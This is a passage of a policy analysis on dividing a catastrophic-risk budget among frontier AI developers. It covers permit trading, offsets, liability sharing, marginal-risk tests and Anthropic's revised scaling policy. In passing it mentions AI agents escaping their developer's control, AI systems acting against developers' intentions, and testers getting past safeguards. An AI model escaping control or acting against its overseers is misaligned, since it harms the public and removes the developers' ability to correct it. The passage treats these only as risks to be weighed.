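Suppose the risk budget is full, developer B poses a risk of 0.3%, and a new company could provide the same service at 0.05%. Replacing B with the newcomer would lower total risk by 0.25 percentage points. But a regulator that used a closed list, or licensed entrants only while room remained, would turn the newcomer away and leave B in place. An offset rule would do better, because at a ratio of 1.1 to 1 the newcomer could enter if incumbents cut their risk by 0.055 percentage points. It would still have to find an incumbent willing to help a rival, and B could keep most of its 0.3%.

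Supporters of stable shares could answer that the shares need not be permanent. Each share could expire after a few years, and the regulator could then reassign it according to how safely the applicants operate. B would have to improve or give up some of its share, and the newcomer would know when it could next apply. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case has a similar expiry condition. It allows for one year of expected improvement in how people use the model, plus a limited amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds either allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

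Measuring safety performance would be difficult, because a developer that has never caused a catastrophe may have been careful or lucky. A newcomer has no record, so its 0.05% would be a forecast. The regulator could look at more common events, such as outside testers getting past a developer's safeguards, and at how quickly the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. These measures can show that one company is clearly worse than another, but they can't reliably rank two careful ones. It would make more sense to take shares from developers that do badly on these measures than to reopen every share because of small differences in estimated risk.

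Expiry also weakens the original argument for stable shares. If A expects to lose its share next year, it has little reason to pay for safety research that will take three years to produce results. The regulator could reduce this problem by promising to renew the share of any developer that meets a published standard, but a stronger promise would leave less room for newcomers.

Expiry rules could encourage a developer to keep a risky model running if withdrawing it meant losing the share attached to it. The US sulphur dioxide trading programme avoided this problem by letting owners of existing power plants keep receiving free allowances after a plant closed. The allowances were based on the plants' fuel use from 1985 to 1987, and Bialek and colleagues conclude that they probably did not affect decisions about when to retire boilers. An AI regulator could let a share run for three years whether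 or not the developer kept the original model running. B could then withdraw its riskiest model at once and use the rest of the term to build a safer one.

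## The case for selling or trading shares

An offset rule requires a new developer to buy its share of the risk limit from an existing one. A trading system extends this requirement to all developers, so any company that wants to pose more risk must buy permits from one that will pose less. Supporters expect careful newcomers to enter fairly cheaply, and the companies that can reduce risk at the lowest cost to make most of the reductions.

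### How cap-and-trade works

Most experience with trading comes from air pollution. The regulator caps total emissions and issues permits that add up to the cap. At the end of each year, every company must hand over enough permits to cover what it emitted or pay a heavy penalty. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to companies for which cutting is expensive. Trading does not change the total number of permits, so the cap stays the same.

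*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) contrasts trading under a fixed cap with a credit programme, in which a company earns credits by emitting less than a baseline. New companies can earn credits too, so total emissions can rise as the industry grows. A credit programme for AI would reward every newcomer that was safer than the baseline, but enough such newcomers would still take total risk past 1%.

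The European Union started the largest carbon market of its time in 2005. Christoph recalls in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* that governments issued too many permits and their price crashed. Regulators later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47%, though trading was not the only cause.

Carbon markets often let companies save unused permits for later years, which is called banking. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere so long that the year of release hardly matters. Banking would be harder to allow under a yearly limit on catastrophic risk. If five developers with shares of 0.2% each used half this year and saved the rest, each could pose a 0.3% risk next year, for a total of about 1.5%. The risk over the two years would be roughly the same as without banking, but the regulator could allow banking only if the budget covered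 more than one year.

### A trade with a sixth developer

Suppose the regulator turns the 1% budget into 100 permits, each covering a risk of 0.01%, and the five incumbents hold 20 each. Developer F arrives with none. Its safeguards are good, so its models pose a risk of only 0.06%, and it needs six permits. C, D and E have no affordable way to reduce their risk, but A and B do. Each further cut costs them more than the one before:

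| Permit freed | Cost to A | Cost to B |
|---|---|---|
| First | $10 million | $20 million |
| Second | $20 million | $40 million |
| Third | $30 million | $60 million |
| Fourth | $40 million | $80 million |
| Fifth | $50 million | $100 million |

At $45 million per permit, A gains by selling four and B by selling two. F buys all six, the number it needs, for $270 million. A spends $100 million on safeguards and receives $180 million, while B spends $60 million and receives $90 million. A now poses a risk of 0.16%, B 0.18% and F 0.06%, and the total is still 1%.

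If the regulator had ordered A and B to free three permits each, the same reduction would have cost $180 million instead of $160 million. The regulator could have found the cheaper split itself only if it knew both companies' costs, which they have reason to exaggerate. With trading, A and B also earn money for their cuts, so a developer that invents a cheap safeguard profits from it instead of losing part of its share.

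F would pay far more if it were careless. With a risk of 0.2%, it would need 20 permits. If the costs in the table kept rising at the same rate, the price would have to reach $140 million per permit before A and B freed that many. F would pay $2.8 billion in total, so it would have a strong reason to spend some of that money on its own safeguards first.

### Selling permits or giving them away

At $45 million each, the 100 permits in the example are worth $4.5 billion. If the regulator gives them to the five incumbents according to past activity, each incumbent receives an asset worth $900 million, while F has to buy every permit it needs. If the regulator auctions them, incumbents and entrants pay the same price and the money goes to the public, which bears the risk.

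In a competitive market, the choice affects who gets rich more than it affects what companies do. Bornstein and Bedi's model of computation, a simple one, makes this clear. A company gets diminishing benefits from using more computation, pays a running cost of a per unit, and can buy or sell permits at a price of b per unit. It does best by using

x = (k / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

units, where k describes how quickly the benefits diminish. If k and a are both 1, a company uses one unit when there is no trading and half a unit when permits cost 3. The number of free permits doesn't appear in the formula. A company with plenty of them still gives up money whenever it uses one that it could have sold.

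The formula assumes that no company can influence the price, and it leaves out how companies raise money. An incumbent with free permits can sell a few to pay for a data centre, while a start-up has to persuade investors to fund its permits before it has any customers. If permits are auctioned, incumbents no longer get them free, but a rich incumbent may still find it easier to pay for them than a start-up does.

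### Three proposals from 2026

Three proposals published in 2026 would apply cap-and-trade to AI. None of them trades the probability of a catastrophe directly.

| Proposal | What it caps | How companies get permits | What happens to entrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christoph | Compute for high-stakes training runs, weighted by risk | Auctions, then trading | They buy permits, and need fewer if their safeguards are strong |
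| Bornstein and Bedi | Power for the computation that runs models | Free in proportion to output, then trading | They receive free permits as they grow, and can sell any they don't need |
| AI Futures Project | Production of AI computing hardware and robots | Sale to the highest bidder, then trading | They buy permits, and published research helps them catch up |

Christoph's proposal, published by the World Economic Forum in February, is the closest to a risk budget. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap the total compute available for them in a given period. Independent evaluators would give each developer a risk multiplier. If a run needed 100 permits at the standard rate, a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 would need 50, and one with a multiplier of 2 would need 200. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the rules, and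 some of the revenue from auctioning permits would pay for auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

Bornstein and Bedi have different aims. They want AI companies to use less energy, and they want academics and small firms to be able to compete with companies that can afford enormous numbers of chips. Their cap covers only the running of models, because they think a cap on training would be harsh and would damage research. Each company's allowance is

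Aᵢ = Oᵢ × B × Cᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the company's output in computing operations, B is a benchmark for how much power an operation should take, and Cᵢ is an adjustment that the regulator can lower for a company that has broken the rules or behaved monopolistically. A company more efficient than the benchmark has permits left over to sell.

This is generous to entrants, but it means the total is not strictly fixed. If a newcomer increases the industry's output by a tenth, the regulator issues about a tenth more permits. The scheme also rewards energy efficiency, which has little to do with safety. A company that halves the power each operation needs can run twice as many copies of a dangerous model on the same allowance.

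The third proposal is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a research group, published in July as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to wait until 2040 before building AI far beyond human ability. Under its permit scheme, quoted in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026), countries "cap their total robot and compute production" and sell permits that companies can then trade freely. The state pays out the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend". Growiec and colleagues compare this to a tax on computing hardware and robots that funds a basic income.

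Plan A sets a high cap that rises quickly. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, the cap lets production grow fourfold a year, and in 2032 it allows the United States 80 million robots and computing power equal to 5 billion NVIDIA H100 chips. A permit for one robot costs about $200,000. The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because the United States would object to limits based on what each country already has. This dispute between countries would resemble the one between incumbents and entrants.

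Plan A also treats additional developers as desirable. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of the plan's principles is to let multiple companies in multiple countries reach comparable capability, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead. Frontier training centres would publish their methods to help them. Under a risk budget, each of those companies would use up part of a limited allowance, whereas Plan A accepts them as protection against one project gaining too much power.

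### Why compute is only a rough guide to risk

All three proposals limit something physical, which makes them much easier to enforce than a limit on probability. Cloud companies already meter and bill for compute. But as Christoph puts it, "Compute is not harm". One developer could use a large amount of compute to train a model with excellent safeguards, while another could use much less to train a model that helps people make weapons.

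The risk multiplier is supposed to correct for this. If Cᵢ is now the compute that developer i uses, mᵢ is its multiplier and K is the number of permits, the rule is

∑mᵢCᵢ ≤ K

If each multiplier accurately reflected the risk per unit of compute, this would be a risk budget in different units. All the difficulty of estimating risk would be in setting the multipliers, mᵢ, and evaluators would have to produce a separate one for every developer. A small change in a developer's multiplier could be worth a great deal of money, so developers would contest it.

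Trading can make evaluation errors worse. Suppose A and B each pose a true risk of 0.2%, but evaluators score A's models at half their real danger. Each permit then covers twice as much true risk for A as for B, so A can afford to outbid B. If B sells A ten permits and shrinks accordingly, B's risk falls by 0.1 percentage points. A expands until its *measured* risk has risen by 0.1 points, so its true risk rises by 0.2. Total measured risk is unchanged, but total true risk is 0.1 points higher. Under fixed shares, the error would stay the same size, whereas trading draws activity towards whichever developer the evaluators have underestimated.

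A carbon regulator has less trouble with this because it can measure emissions at the smokestack. Christoph's comparison with banking is closer, because bank regulators require more capital against riskier loans and also have to deal with banks that game the measurements. Christoph argues that imperfect prices still work better than none. That may be true for encouraging safety, but it doesn't show that the permits keep total risk below 1%.

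A fixed amount of compute also becomes more dangerous over time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warned that progress in hardware and software would gradually erode controls based on compute. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The price of compute has never fallen that fast, so cheaper hardware can't explain all of the drop. If the compute needed for some dangerous ability halved each year, a regulator would have to halve the cap each year to keep the same number of developers from reaching that ability. Developers could also split a large training run into smaller ones that each fall below the threshold, a problem Christoph acknowledges.

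### Hoarding permits

Trading keeps costs low only if no company can control the market. *Tradable Emission Rights and Strategic Interaction* (von der Fehr, 1993) credits W. David Montgomery with showing in 1972 that tradable permits can meet a pollution standard at the lowest cost, under conditions that include perfect competition. A market with five sellers is far from perfectly competitive.

Hahn (1984), in *Market Power and Transferable Property Rights*, studied how one large company would trade pollution permits if every other company were too small to affect the price. A large seller offers too few permits, which keeps the price up, and a large buyer buys too few, which keeps it down. Either way, the industry spends more than necessary on reducing pollution.

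Suppose A is the only developer with permits to sell and has the costs in the table above. Buyers will pay $90 million for one permit, but the price has to fall by $10 million for each additional permit A wants to sell. If A acted like a seller in a competitive market, it would sell five at $50 million each and make a profit of $100 million. But it can make $150 million by selling only three, at $70 million each. The risk ceiling still holds, but the buyers don't get a fourth permit, which A could have freed for $40 million and for which they would have paid $60 million.

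In Hahn's model, the problem of market power disappears if the large company's free allocation exactly matches the number of permits it would use in a competitive market, because it then has no reason to buy or sell. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, points out that a regulator rarely knows enough to set that allocation correctly, and that politics would stop it from constantly adjusting the allocations. The regulator would have to estimate every AI developer's safety costs, and trading was meant to make those estimates unnecessary.

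Hahn's company wants to make money on the permits themselves, but an AI incumbent might care more about hurting a competitor that needs them. Misiolek and Elder (1989), in *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights*, considered a dominant company whose smaller rivals sell the same product. According to von der Fehr's summary of their main result, the dominant company manipulates the permit market to raise its rivals' costs. This can make Hahn's problem better or worse. For example, a large buyer that would otherwise buy too few permits may buy more to hurt its rivals, and end up closer to the efficient number.

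Von der Fehr asked when one company would profit from owning every permit. In a model with two identical companies, their combined profits are often highest when one holds all the permits and the other shuts down. The survivor can then pay its rival to leave and still be better off. An ordinary merger is less secure because higher prices attract new companies, whereas nobody can enter an industry if someone else owns the permits they need. The strategy works best when the products are similar, costs don't rise much as a company grows, and a company can't operate profitably without permits.

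Frontier AI fits these conditions well. Developers sell similar services, larger ones often have an advantage, and under a strict budget a company without permits couldn't operate. Von der Fehr thought market power was probably a limited problem in most air pollution programmes because they covered so many sources. Even so, Montero reports that four companies received 43% of the permits in the US sulphur market for 1995 to 1999. Ownership is more concentrated in the AI example, where five companies hold all the permits.

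F needs six permits, which cost $270 million at the competitive price. If F's arrival would reduce the incumbents' profits by $1 billion, they could together pay twice that price to keep the permits from F and still be better off, even if they never used them. Leaving the six permits unused would reduce total risk by 0.06 percentage points, so the public would be slightly safer but would have one fewer company to choose from.

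A regulator could make hoarding harder by limiting how many permits one group of companies may hold and by having permits expire each year. It could also require owners to offer unused permits for sale. That rule would need an exception for a modest safety margin, or it would penalise developers for staying safely below their limits.

### A reserve for new entrants

The regulator can also reserve some permits for new entrants from the start. The EU's 2009 directive on emissions trading set aside 5% of all permits for 2013 to 2020, or about 780 million tonnes' worth, for this purpose. A company that opened a new plant in an industry eligible for free permits could draw on the reserve instead of buying all its permits from competitors, and an existing plant could use it for a major expansion. The directive allowed up to 300 million permits from the reserve to go to demonstration projects for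 carbon capture and new forms of renewable energy. Much of the rest was still unclaimed when the period ended, and for the 2020s the EU created a new reserve from 200 million permits and free permits left over from earlier years.

A 5% reserve would be too small for AI. It would cover a risk of 0.05%, slightly less than F needs and a quarter of what a developer at 0.2% would need. Carbon markets cover thousands of plants, most of which emit a tiny share of the total, while a single new frontier developer might need a fifth of the budget. To guarantee room for one such entrant, the regulator would have to reserve 20 permits, leaving each incumbent with 16.

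The EU's experience also suggests that the rules for using a reserve matter as much as its size. If incumbents could claim permits from the reserve to expand, they might empty it before an entrant arrived. An AI regulator could limit the reserve to independent newcomers and auction whatever remained at the end of each year. But the auctioned permits would have to expire quickly, or the reserve would be empty when the next entrant arrived.

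### Charging for risk instead of capping it

Companies can hoard permits because the number of permits is fixed. A regulator could avoid this by setting a price on risk, as pollution taxes do for emissions, and letting companies pose as much risk as they are willing to pay for. At $45 million for each 0.01% of risk, F would pay the government $270 million, and no incumbent could block it by buying up permits.

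A and B would still make the same cuts as before, because each of those cuts costs less than the charge. But a charge fixes the price of risk rather than the total, so the results would differ when a seventh developer, G, arrived with another 0.06% of risk. Under the charge, G would pay its $270 million and total risk would rise to about 1.06%. Under the cap, the price of a permit would have to rise to at least $80 million, A and B would make further cuts, and total risk would stay at 1%.

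Expected harm rises in proportion to probability, so going from 1% to 1.01% adds as much expected harm as going from 0.5% to 0.51%. A strict cap at 1% could keep out a very useful company to prevent a tiny increase in risk, which is a good argument for the charge. The cap makes more sense if 1% is the most risk the public has agreed to accept.

A charge would also require the regulator to put a price on catastrophe. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) cites an estimate that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A 0.01% chance of losing that much has an expected cost of $1.6 billion, about 35 times the permit price in the example. If reducing risk cost only $45 million per permit, a 1% ceiling would be far too loose, and the regulator should tighten it until the price was much higher.

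### Making developers pay for one another's catastrophes

Friedman's own proposal uses liability to put a price on risk. The threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent if a catastrophe would cause more damage than the company could pay for, because the victims would bear the rest. Under shared residual liability, the other frontier companies would pay what the responsible one could not. Friedman models this on US state funds that pay claims when an insurance company fails. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, under a formula that might include compute, model size and AI revenue.

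Spreading the cost could tempt a company to be careless. Friedman's simplest answer is to make the company responsible for the harm use up its own money before the others pay anything. The others would then have a reason to watch it closely. They might agree on safety standards, share techniques for keeping models under control, or require outside audits. They could also insure one another, with better terms for members that took more precautions, as many large US law firms do. Competitors may notice reckless behaviour sooner than a regulator would because they have the technical knowledge, and they can act without waiting for new rules.

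How this would affect an entrant depends on its risk and its wealth. Suppose a catastrophe at any company would leave $100 billion of damage unpaid, and the other companies would split the bill equally. With five developers at 0.2% each, an incumbent's expected bill for the other four is $200 million a year. The table shows how that changes when a sixth developer arrives:

| Sixth developer | Expected yearly bill for each incumbent |
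|---|---|
| 0.06% risk, able to pay its part | $172 million |
| 0.2% risk, able to pay its part | $200 million |
| 0.3% risk, able to pay its part | $220 million |
| 0.06% risk, unable to pay | $212 million |

A careful, well-funded newcomer takes on part of the incumbents' liability, so they pay less. Incumbents therefore have a financial reason to make a newcomer safer, and to keep it out if it is riskier than they are. But they also have a reason to keep out a very safe newcomer that has no money. The regulator might let such a company buy insurance instead of holding large reserves, if any insurer would sell it.

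These calculations leave out competition. An incumbent might save $28 million a year in expected liability by admitting F but lose far more in sales. The arrangements that let companies police one another would then give it ways to exclude F. It could press for audits that only a large company can afford, or refuse F membership of the insurance group, claiming that F's safeguards were inadequate. Friedman suggests that the law might exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules, which would protect useful cooperation but could also protect a boycott of F.

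A narrower exemption would let companies share safety techniques and report dangerous conduct, but would not let them decide who may enter the industry. An independent body could set the standards for joining, hear appeals from companies that were refused, and require the insurance group to accept anyone who qualified. Incumbents would still have a reason to look for weaknesses in F's safeguards, but they would have to convince a body that didn't compete with F.

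## The case for judging each release only by the risk it adds

Cutting shares, requiring offsets and trading permits all start from a limit on total risk. A regulator could instead assess how much each release adds to existing risk and allow it if the addition is small. The regulator would not have to set a total limit or divide it among developers, and later developers would face the same test as earlier ones.

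### What would change if one developer stopped

A developer's marginal risk is the difference between total risk with its models and total risk without them:

mᵢ = R(with i) − R(without i)

The second term has to account for what everyone else would do if developer i stopped. Suppose A, one of the five developers in the running example, withdraws its models. A's absolute risk of 0.2% disappears, but many of its users, including the malicious ones, move to B, C, D and E. If that adds 0.15 percentage points to the risk from the other four, total risk falls by only 0.05 points, which is A's marginal risk.

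If A was the most careful of the five, its withdrawal could make a catastrophe more likely. Its users might move to companies with weaker filters and add 0.25 points of risk there, more than the 0.2 points that A had contributed. A would also have less money for safety research and less influence over regulation, and a careless company might take the lead. A regulator that looked only at A's share would count the withdrawal as an improvement.

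The argument is strongest for misuse. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so removing the best-guarded model may change little. The argument is weaker for accidents inside a company. If the danger is that A's own AI agents will escape its control, stopping A removes it, unless a competitor expands to take A's place.

Marginal risks also don't add up to the total. If all five developers are in A's original position, each has a marginal risk of 0.05%, for a sum of 0.25%. But if all five stopped together, users would have no other developer to switch to, and total risk would fall by the full 1%. Each company can correctly report that stopping alone would achieve little, but the five figures together leave out three-quarters of the risk. So marginal risk is a better guide for a company acting alone than for a regulator that can act on all five at once.

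### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic adopted much of this reasoning in February 2026, when it rewrote its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The previous version, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels".

That commitment had long included an exception for other companies' conduct. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, the 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the broader second version, if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic could lower its own safeguards while pressing the US government to act.

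In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on every developer, which makes safety a collective-action problem. If one company paused to add safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version on 2 December.

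The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep at least its current protections against helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. But security strong enough to stop a government from stealing model weights is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund describe this as a change in the starting point. Anthropic used to start with strict future safeguards, which it could relax if competitors were lax. Now it starts with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

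Williams and Freund doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused under the old policy. They argue that if it had kept the promise and then used the exception, it would have had an incentive to call its marginal risk small even when it wasn't. They prefer a company to be open about what it will not do alone. But they expect that a company admitting to unacceptable risk in a report will cause less alarm than a pause would have. They also worry that other companies will weaken their promises without copying Anthropic's new disclosures.

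### Extra conditions for using the argument

Under the new policy, Anthropic can go ahead even if it believes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry. If it justifies that decision partly by marginal risk, it has to explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how the comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models or building better ones;
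- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision on a risk report. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, must also approve the report.

These conditions make it harder to quietly use marginal risk as an excuse. But Anthropic decides whether industry-wide risk is high and whether marginal risk played a major role. The board and the trust also have no limit on total risk to apply, so they could approve ten reports in a row that each correctly found Anthropic had added little risk.

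### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic makes three more promises that depend on what other companies do. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
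- If every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of that kind, Anthropic will at least match their overall reduction of risk. It will delay its own work until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

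None of these promises requires a delay in a close race against a careless competitor, which is the situation the collective-action argument is about. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the promises don't cover.

A new developer can therefore loosen Anthropic's commitments, whereas a shared budget would require more of the incumbents. Suppose Anthropic and four competitors all have highly capable models and strong safeguards, so that the second promise applies. A sixth developer then arrives with a similar model and poor safeguards. If a 1% budget with shared cuts were already used up, the incumbents would have to become safer to make room for the newcomer. Under Anthropic's policy, the promise to delay would lapse because not every competitor would have strong safeguards. Anthropic might keep its safeguards anyway, but it would be free to decide.

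A narrower clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another company releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other company. That last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but it requires little if the other company is very careless. If the other company's safeguards prevented 50% of the risk, OpenAI could weaken its own from preventing 90% to preventing 60% and still meet the condition. The only limit on such a change would then be OpenAI's own estimate of overall risk.

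The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets a company skip some outside evaluation of a model that is at least as safe as an earlier one, provided that the earlier model's risks were acceptable. A dangerous model therefore can't serve as the point of comparison, whereas OpenAI's clause allows a competitor's dangerous model to justify weaker safeguards. Each company must also still decide under the EU code whether its own model's risk is acceptable.

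### What Anthropic's risk reports have relied on

No published risk report appears to have used marginal risk to justify going ahead despite high absolute risk. The first report under the new policy, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was published in February and rated the risk from each of four threats as low or very low. For at least three of them, Anthropic said the same rating applied to both marginal and absolute risk. Because it considered the risk low across the industry, it did not need to argue that its own contribution was small.

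In the February report, Anthropic also acknowledges that it may speed up other developers, an effect that a simple marginal test could miss. Other developers can train their models on its models' outputs, learn from its methods, or attract investment because it has shown that AI is profitable. Those developers may then build equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. In the formula above, this makes R(without i) smaller and Anthropic's marginal risk larger. Anthropic calls these effects hard to quantify and treats them as caveats to its low ratings.

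The second report came out in August. The blogger thezvi reviewed it in *Anthropic Risk Report* and found that it again covers both measures. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that AI systems act against their developers' intentions (misalignment) from very low to low. It also concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test, partly because the company sets an example for others and supports some safety laws. This reasoning resembles the argument for keeping a careful developer in front, but it is about benefits and doesn't depend on other companies posing a high risk.

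Later reports may have to cover more serious risks. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish article, cites a November Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy.

### How ten small additions become a large one

The main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that small additions accumulate. The *International AI Safety Report* and the threshold recommendations by Raman and colleagues both raise it. To see how this could happen, suppose that total risk starts at 1% and the regulator allows any release that adds no more than 0.1 percentage points to the total at the time. Ten releases each add exactly that much:

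| Release | Total before | Total after | Increase the regulator tests | Increase since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 1.1% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 2nd | 1.1% | 1.2% | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 5th | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| 10th | 1.9% | 2.0% | 0.1 points | 1.0 point |

Every release passes the test, but total risk doubles. Total risk would rise faster under a proportional test. If each release could add a tenth of the existing risk, ten releases would raise the total from 1% to about 2.6%.

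Developers could also split a large increase in risk across several releases. A model that adds 0.3 points fails the test, but three successive versions that add 0.1 points each all pass. If the regulator instead limited the risk each developer could add in a month, ten developers could still add ten times that limit in total.

The rising baseline also makes the test easier for later companies. The first model able to help with a certain weapon may add a lot of risk, while a second model with the same ability adds much less. Under the Clean Air Act, late arrivals have to fit into whatever room is left, but here they benefit from the risk that earlier releases have already added. That would help new companies compete, but it would also reward a developer for waiting until another company had released something dangerous, especially if the other company had published the weights and could not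 take them back.

Supporters of the marginal test can fairly defend the tenth developer, because its release adds only 0.1 points and refusing it would leave the other nine in place. But the regulator also approved the other nine, and it could have set a rule that took later releases into account.

### Comparing every release with the same date

One way to stop the baseline from rising is to fix it at a past date. Anthropic does something like this for one of its danger thresholds, which covers models that could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A model released in 2027 can therefore still meet the threshold even if a 2026 model already provides the same help.

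Whether a fixed baseline would stop the total from rising depends on what the regulator compares with it. Suppose the ten releases are successive versions of one model, each replacing the last and 0.1 points more dangerous. The second version would fail because it would be 0.2 points above the baseline. But if the releases come from ten different companies, each might be only 0.1 points more dangerous than the 2023 baseline. If the regulator compared each release with that baseline separately, all ten would pass, and the total would still rise by a point.

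To prevent that, the regulator would have to compare the *combined* risk of all ten with the baseline. If the baseline is 1% and the permitted increase is 0.1 percentage points, total risk can never exceed 1.1%, which amounts to a fixed risk budget. The first release would use up the whole increase, as the first factory can under the clean-air rules, and the regulator would again have to decide whether to cut shares, require offsets or sell permits.

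A fixed date also becomes harder to use as time passes. In 2030, evaluators would have to estimate what the risk would have been if AI had stopped improving in 2023, even though criminals, laboratories and defences would have changed since then.

### Limiting how fast risk can rise

A regulator could accept some increase in total risk but limit how fast it rises. If each of ten developers could add 0.1 points a year, the total could rise by one point a year, and an eleventh developer would make that 1.1 points. If the limit of 0.1 points applied to the whole industry, ten developers could add 0.01 points each if they shared it equally, and an eleventh would reduce that to about 0.009. An industry-wide limit would therefore lead to the same disputes over how much risk each developer may add.

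Total risk would still be limited much less strictly than under a fixed ceiling. If the yearly risk starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points each year, it reaches 1.9% in the tenth year. The probability of at least one catastrophe over the decade is then about 13.6%, compared with 9.6% if the yearly risk stays at 1%.

Supporters could reply that a slow rise leaves time to prepare. Governments could stockpile vaccines and companies could fix software weaknesses, perhaps quickly enough to offset the danger from new models. But if these defences fell behind, the regulator would have to stop the increases at some point, and that point would be a ceiling on total risk.

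It would also need a reliable way to measure the rate. Anthropic has tried to define a threshold for a different rate, the point at which AI doubles the pace of its own progress. It revised the definition in April and again in July 2026, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Progress in AI abilities is probably much easier to measure than changes in the chance of a catastrophe.

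### Reporting absolute risk as well

A lighter remedy would keep the marginal test but require every developer to report absolute risk too. Anthropic already promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is limited. Such reports wouldn't create a budget, because no particular total would stop a release. But they could help the public notice that the total had doubled in the ten-release example, which would be hard to see from ten separate reports of a 0.1-point increase.

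Adding a limit to these reports could quickly turn them into a risk budget. In its February report, Anthropic defined absolute risk as the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. By that definition, a new competitor would raise a developer's figure even if that developer changed nothing. If a regulator capped absolute risk at 1% and six developers shared it equally, each would have to stay at or below 0.167%.

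Current reports are too imprecise for that. Nobody can add up several companies' ratings of "low", and the numbers behind such ratings can be very uncertain. By thezvi's account, the August report cites estimates for a catastrophic attack with a new biological or chemical weapon that range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference. To calculate marginal risk, a developer would have to subtract one such estimate from another accurately enough to detect a difference of 0.1 points.

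Absolute ratings can also be wrong. In August, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over about eleven months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). According to thezvi, Anthropic also decided that month that it should have rated biological risk low in February, rather than very low.

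Outside reviewers can prompt corrections. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and expected Anthropic to update the public version. But reviewers depend on the company for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed part of the August report for METR, using only Anthropic's internal version, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a less cooperative company could use the same right to suppress criticism.

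The conditions in Anthropic's policy may also discourage high ratings. If Anthropic rates industry-wide risk as low, it doesn't have to disclose more about marginal risk or get the board's approval. A regulator could remove that incentive by requiring the same disclosures from every developer, however it rates the risk.

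## The case against any fixed budget: regulatory capture and lost competition

Under a fixed budget, whoever estimates developers' risks also decides which companies may compete, because a developer without a share of the budget can't operate. Critics of AI regulation expect the largest companies to gain influence over any such system and use that influence to keep newcomers out. They also argue that the public would lose the products and lower prices newcomers would have brought.

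### How an industry can capture its regulator

The best-known theory of regulatory capture comes from the economist George Stigler. His paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, because the gains go to a few companies while the costs are spread over many people. Suppose that keeping out a sixth AI developer is worth $200 million a year to each of the five incumbents and costs each of 200 million customers $10 a year. The customers lose $2 billion a year, twice what the incumbents gain. But each incumbent will pay for lobbyists, and hardly any customer will spend a day fighting a rule that costs $10 a year.

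Stigler listed four things that industries seek from governments: subsidies, control over entry, control over substitutes, and fixed prices. A risk budget could provide two of them. It limits entry by design, and strict treatment of open-weight releases would restrict a substitute for the closed models that most incumbents sell.

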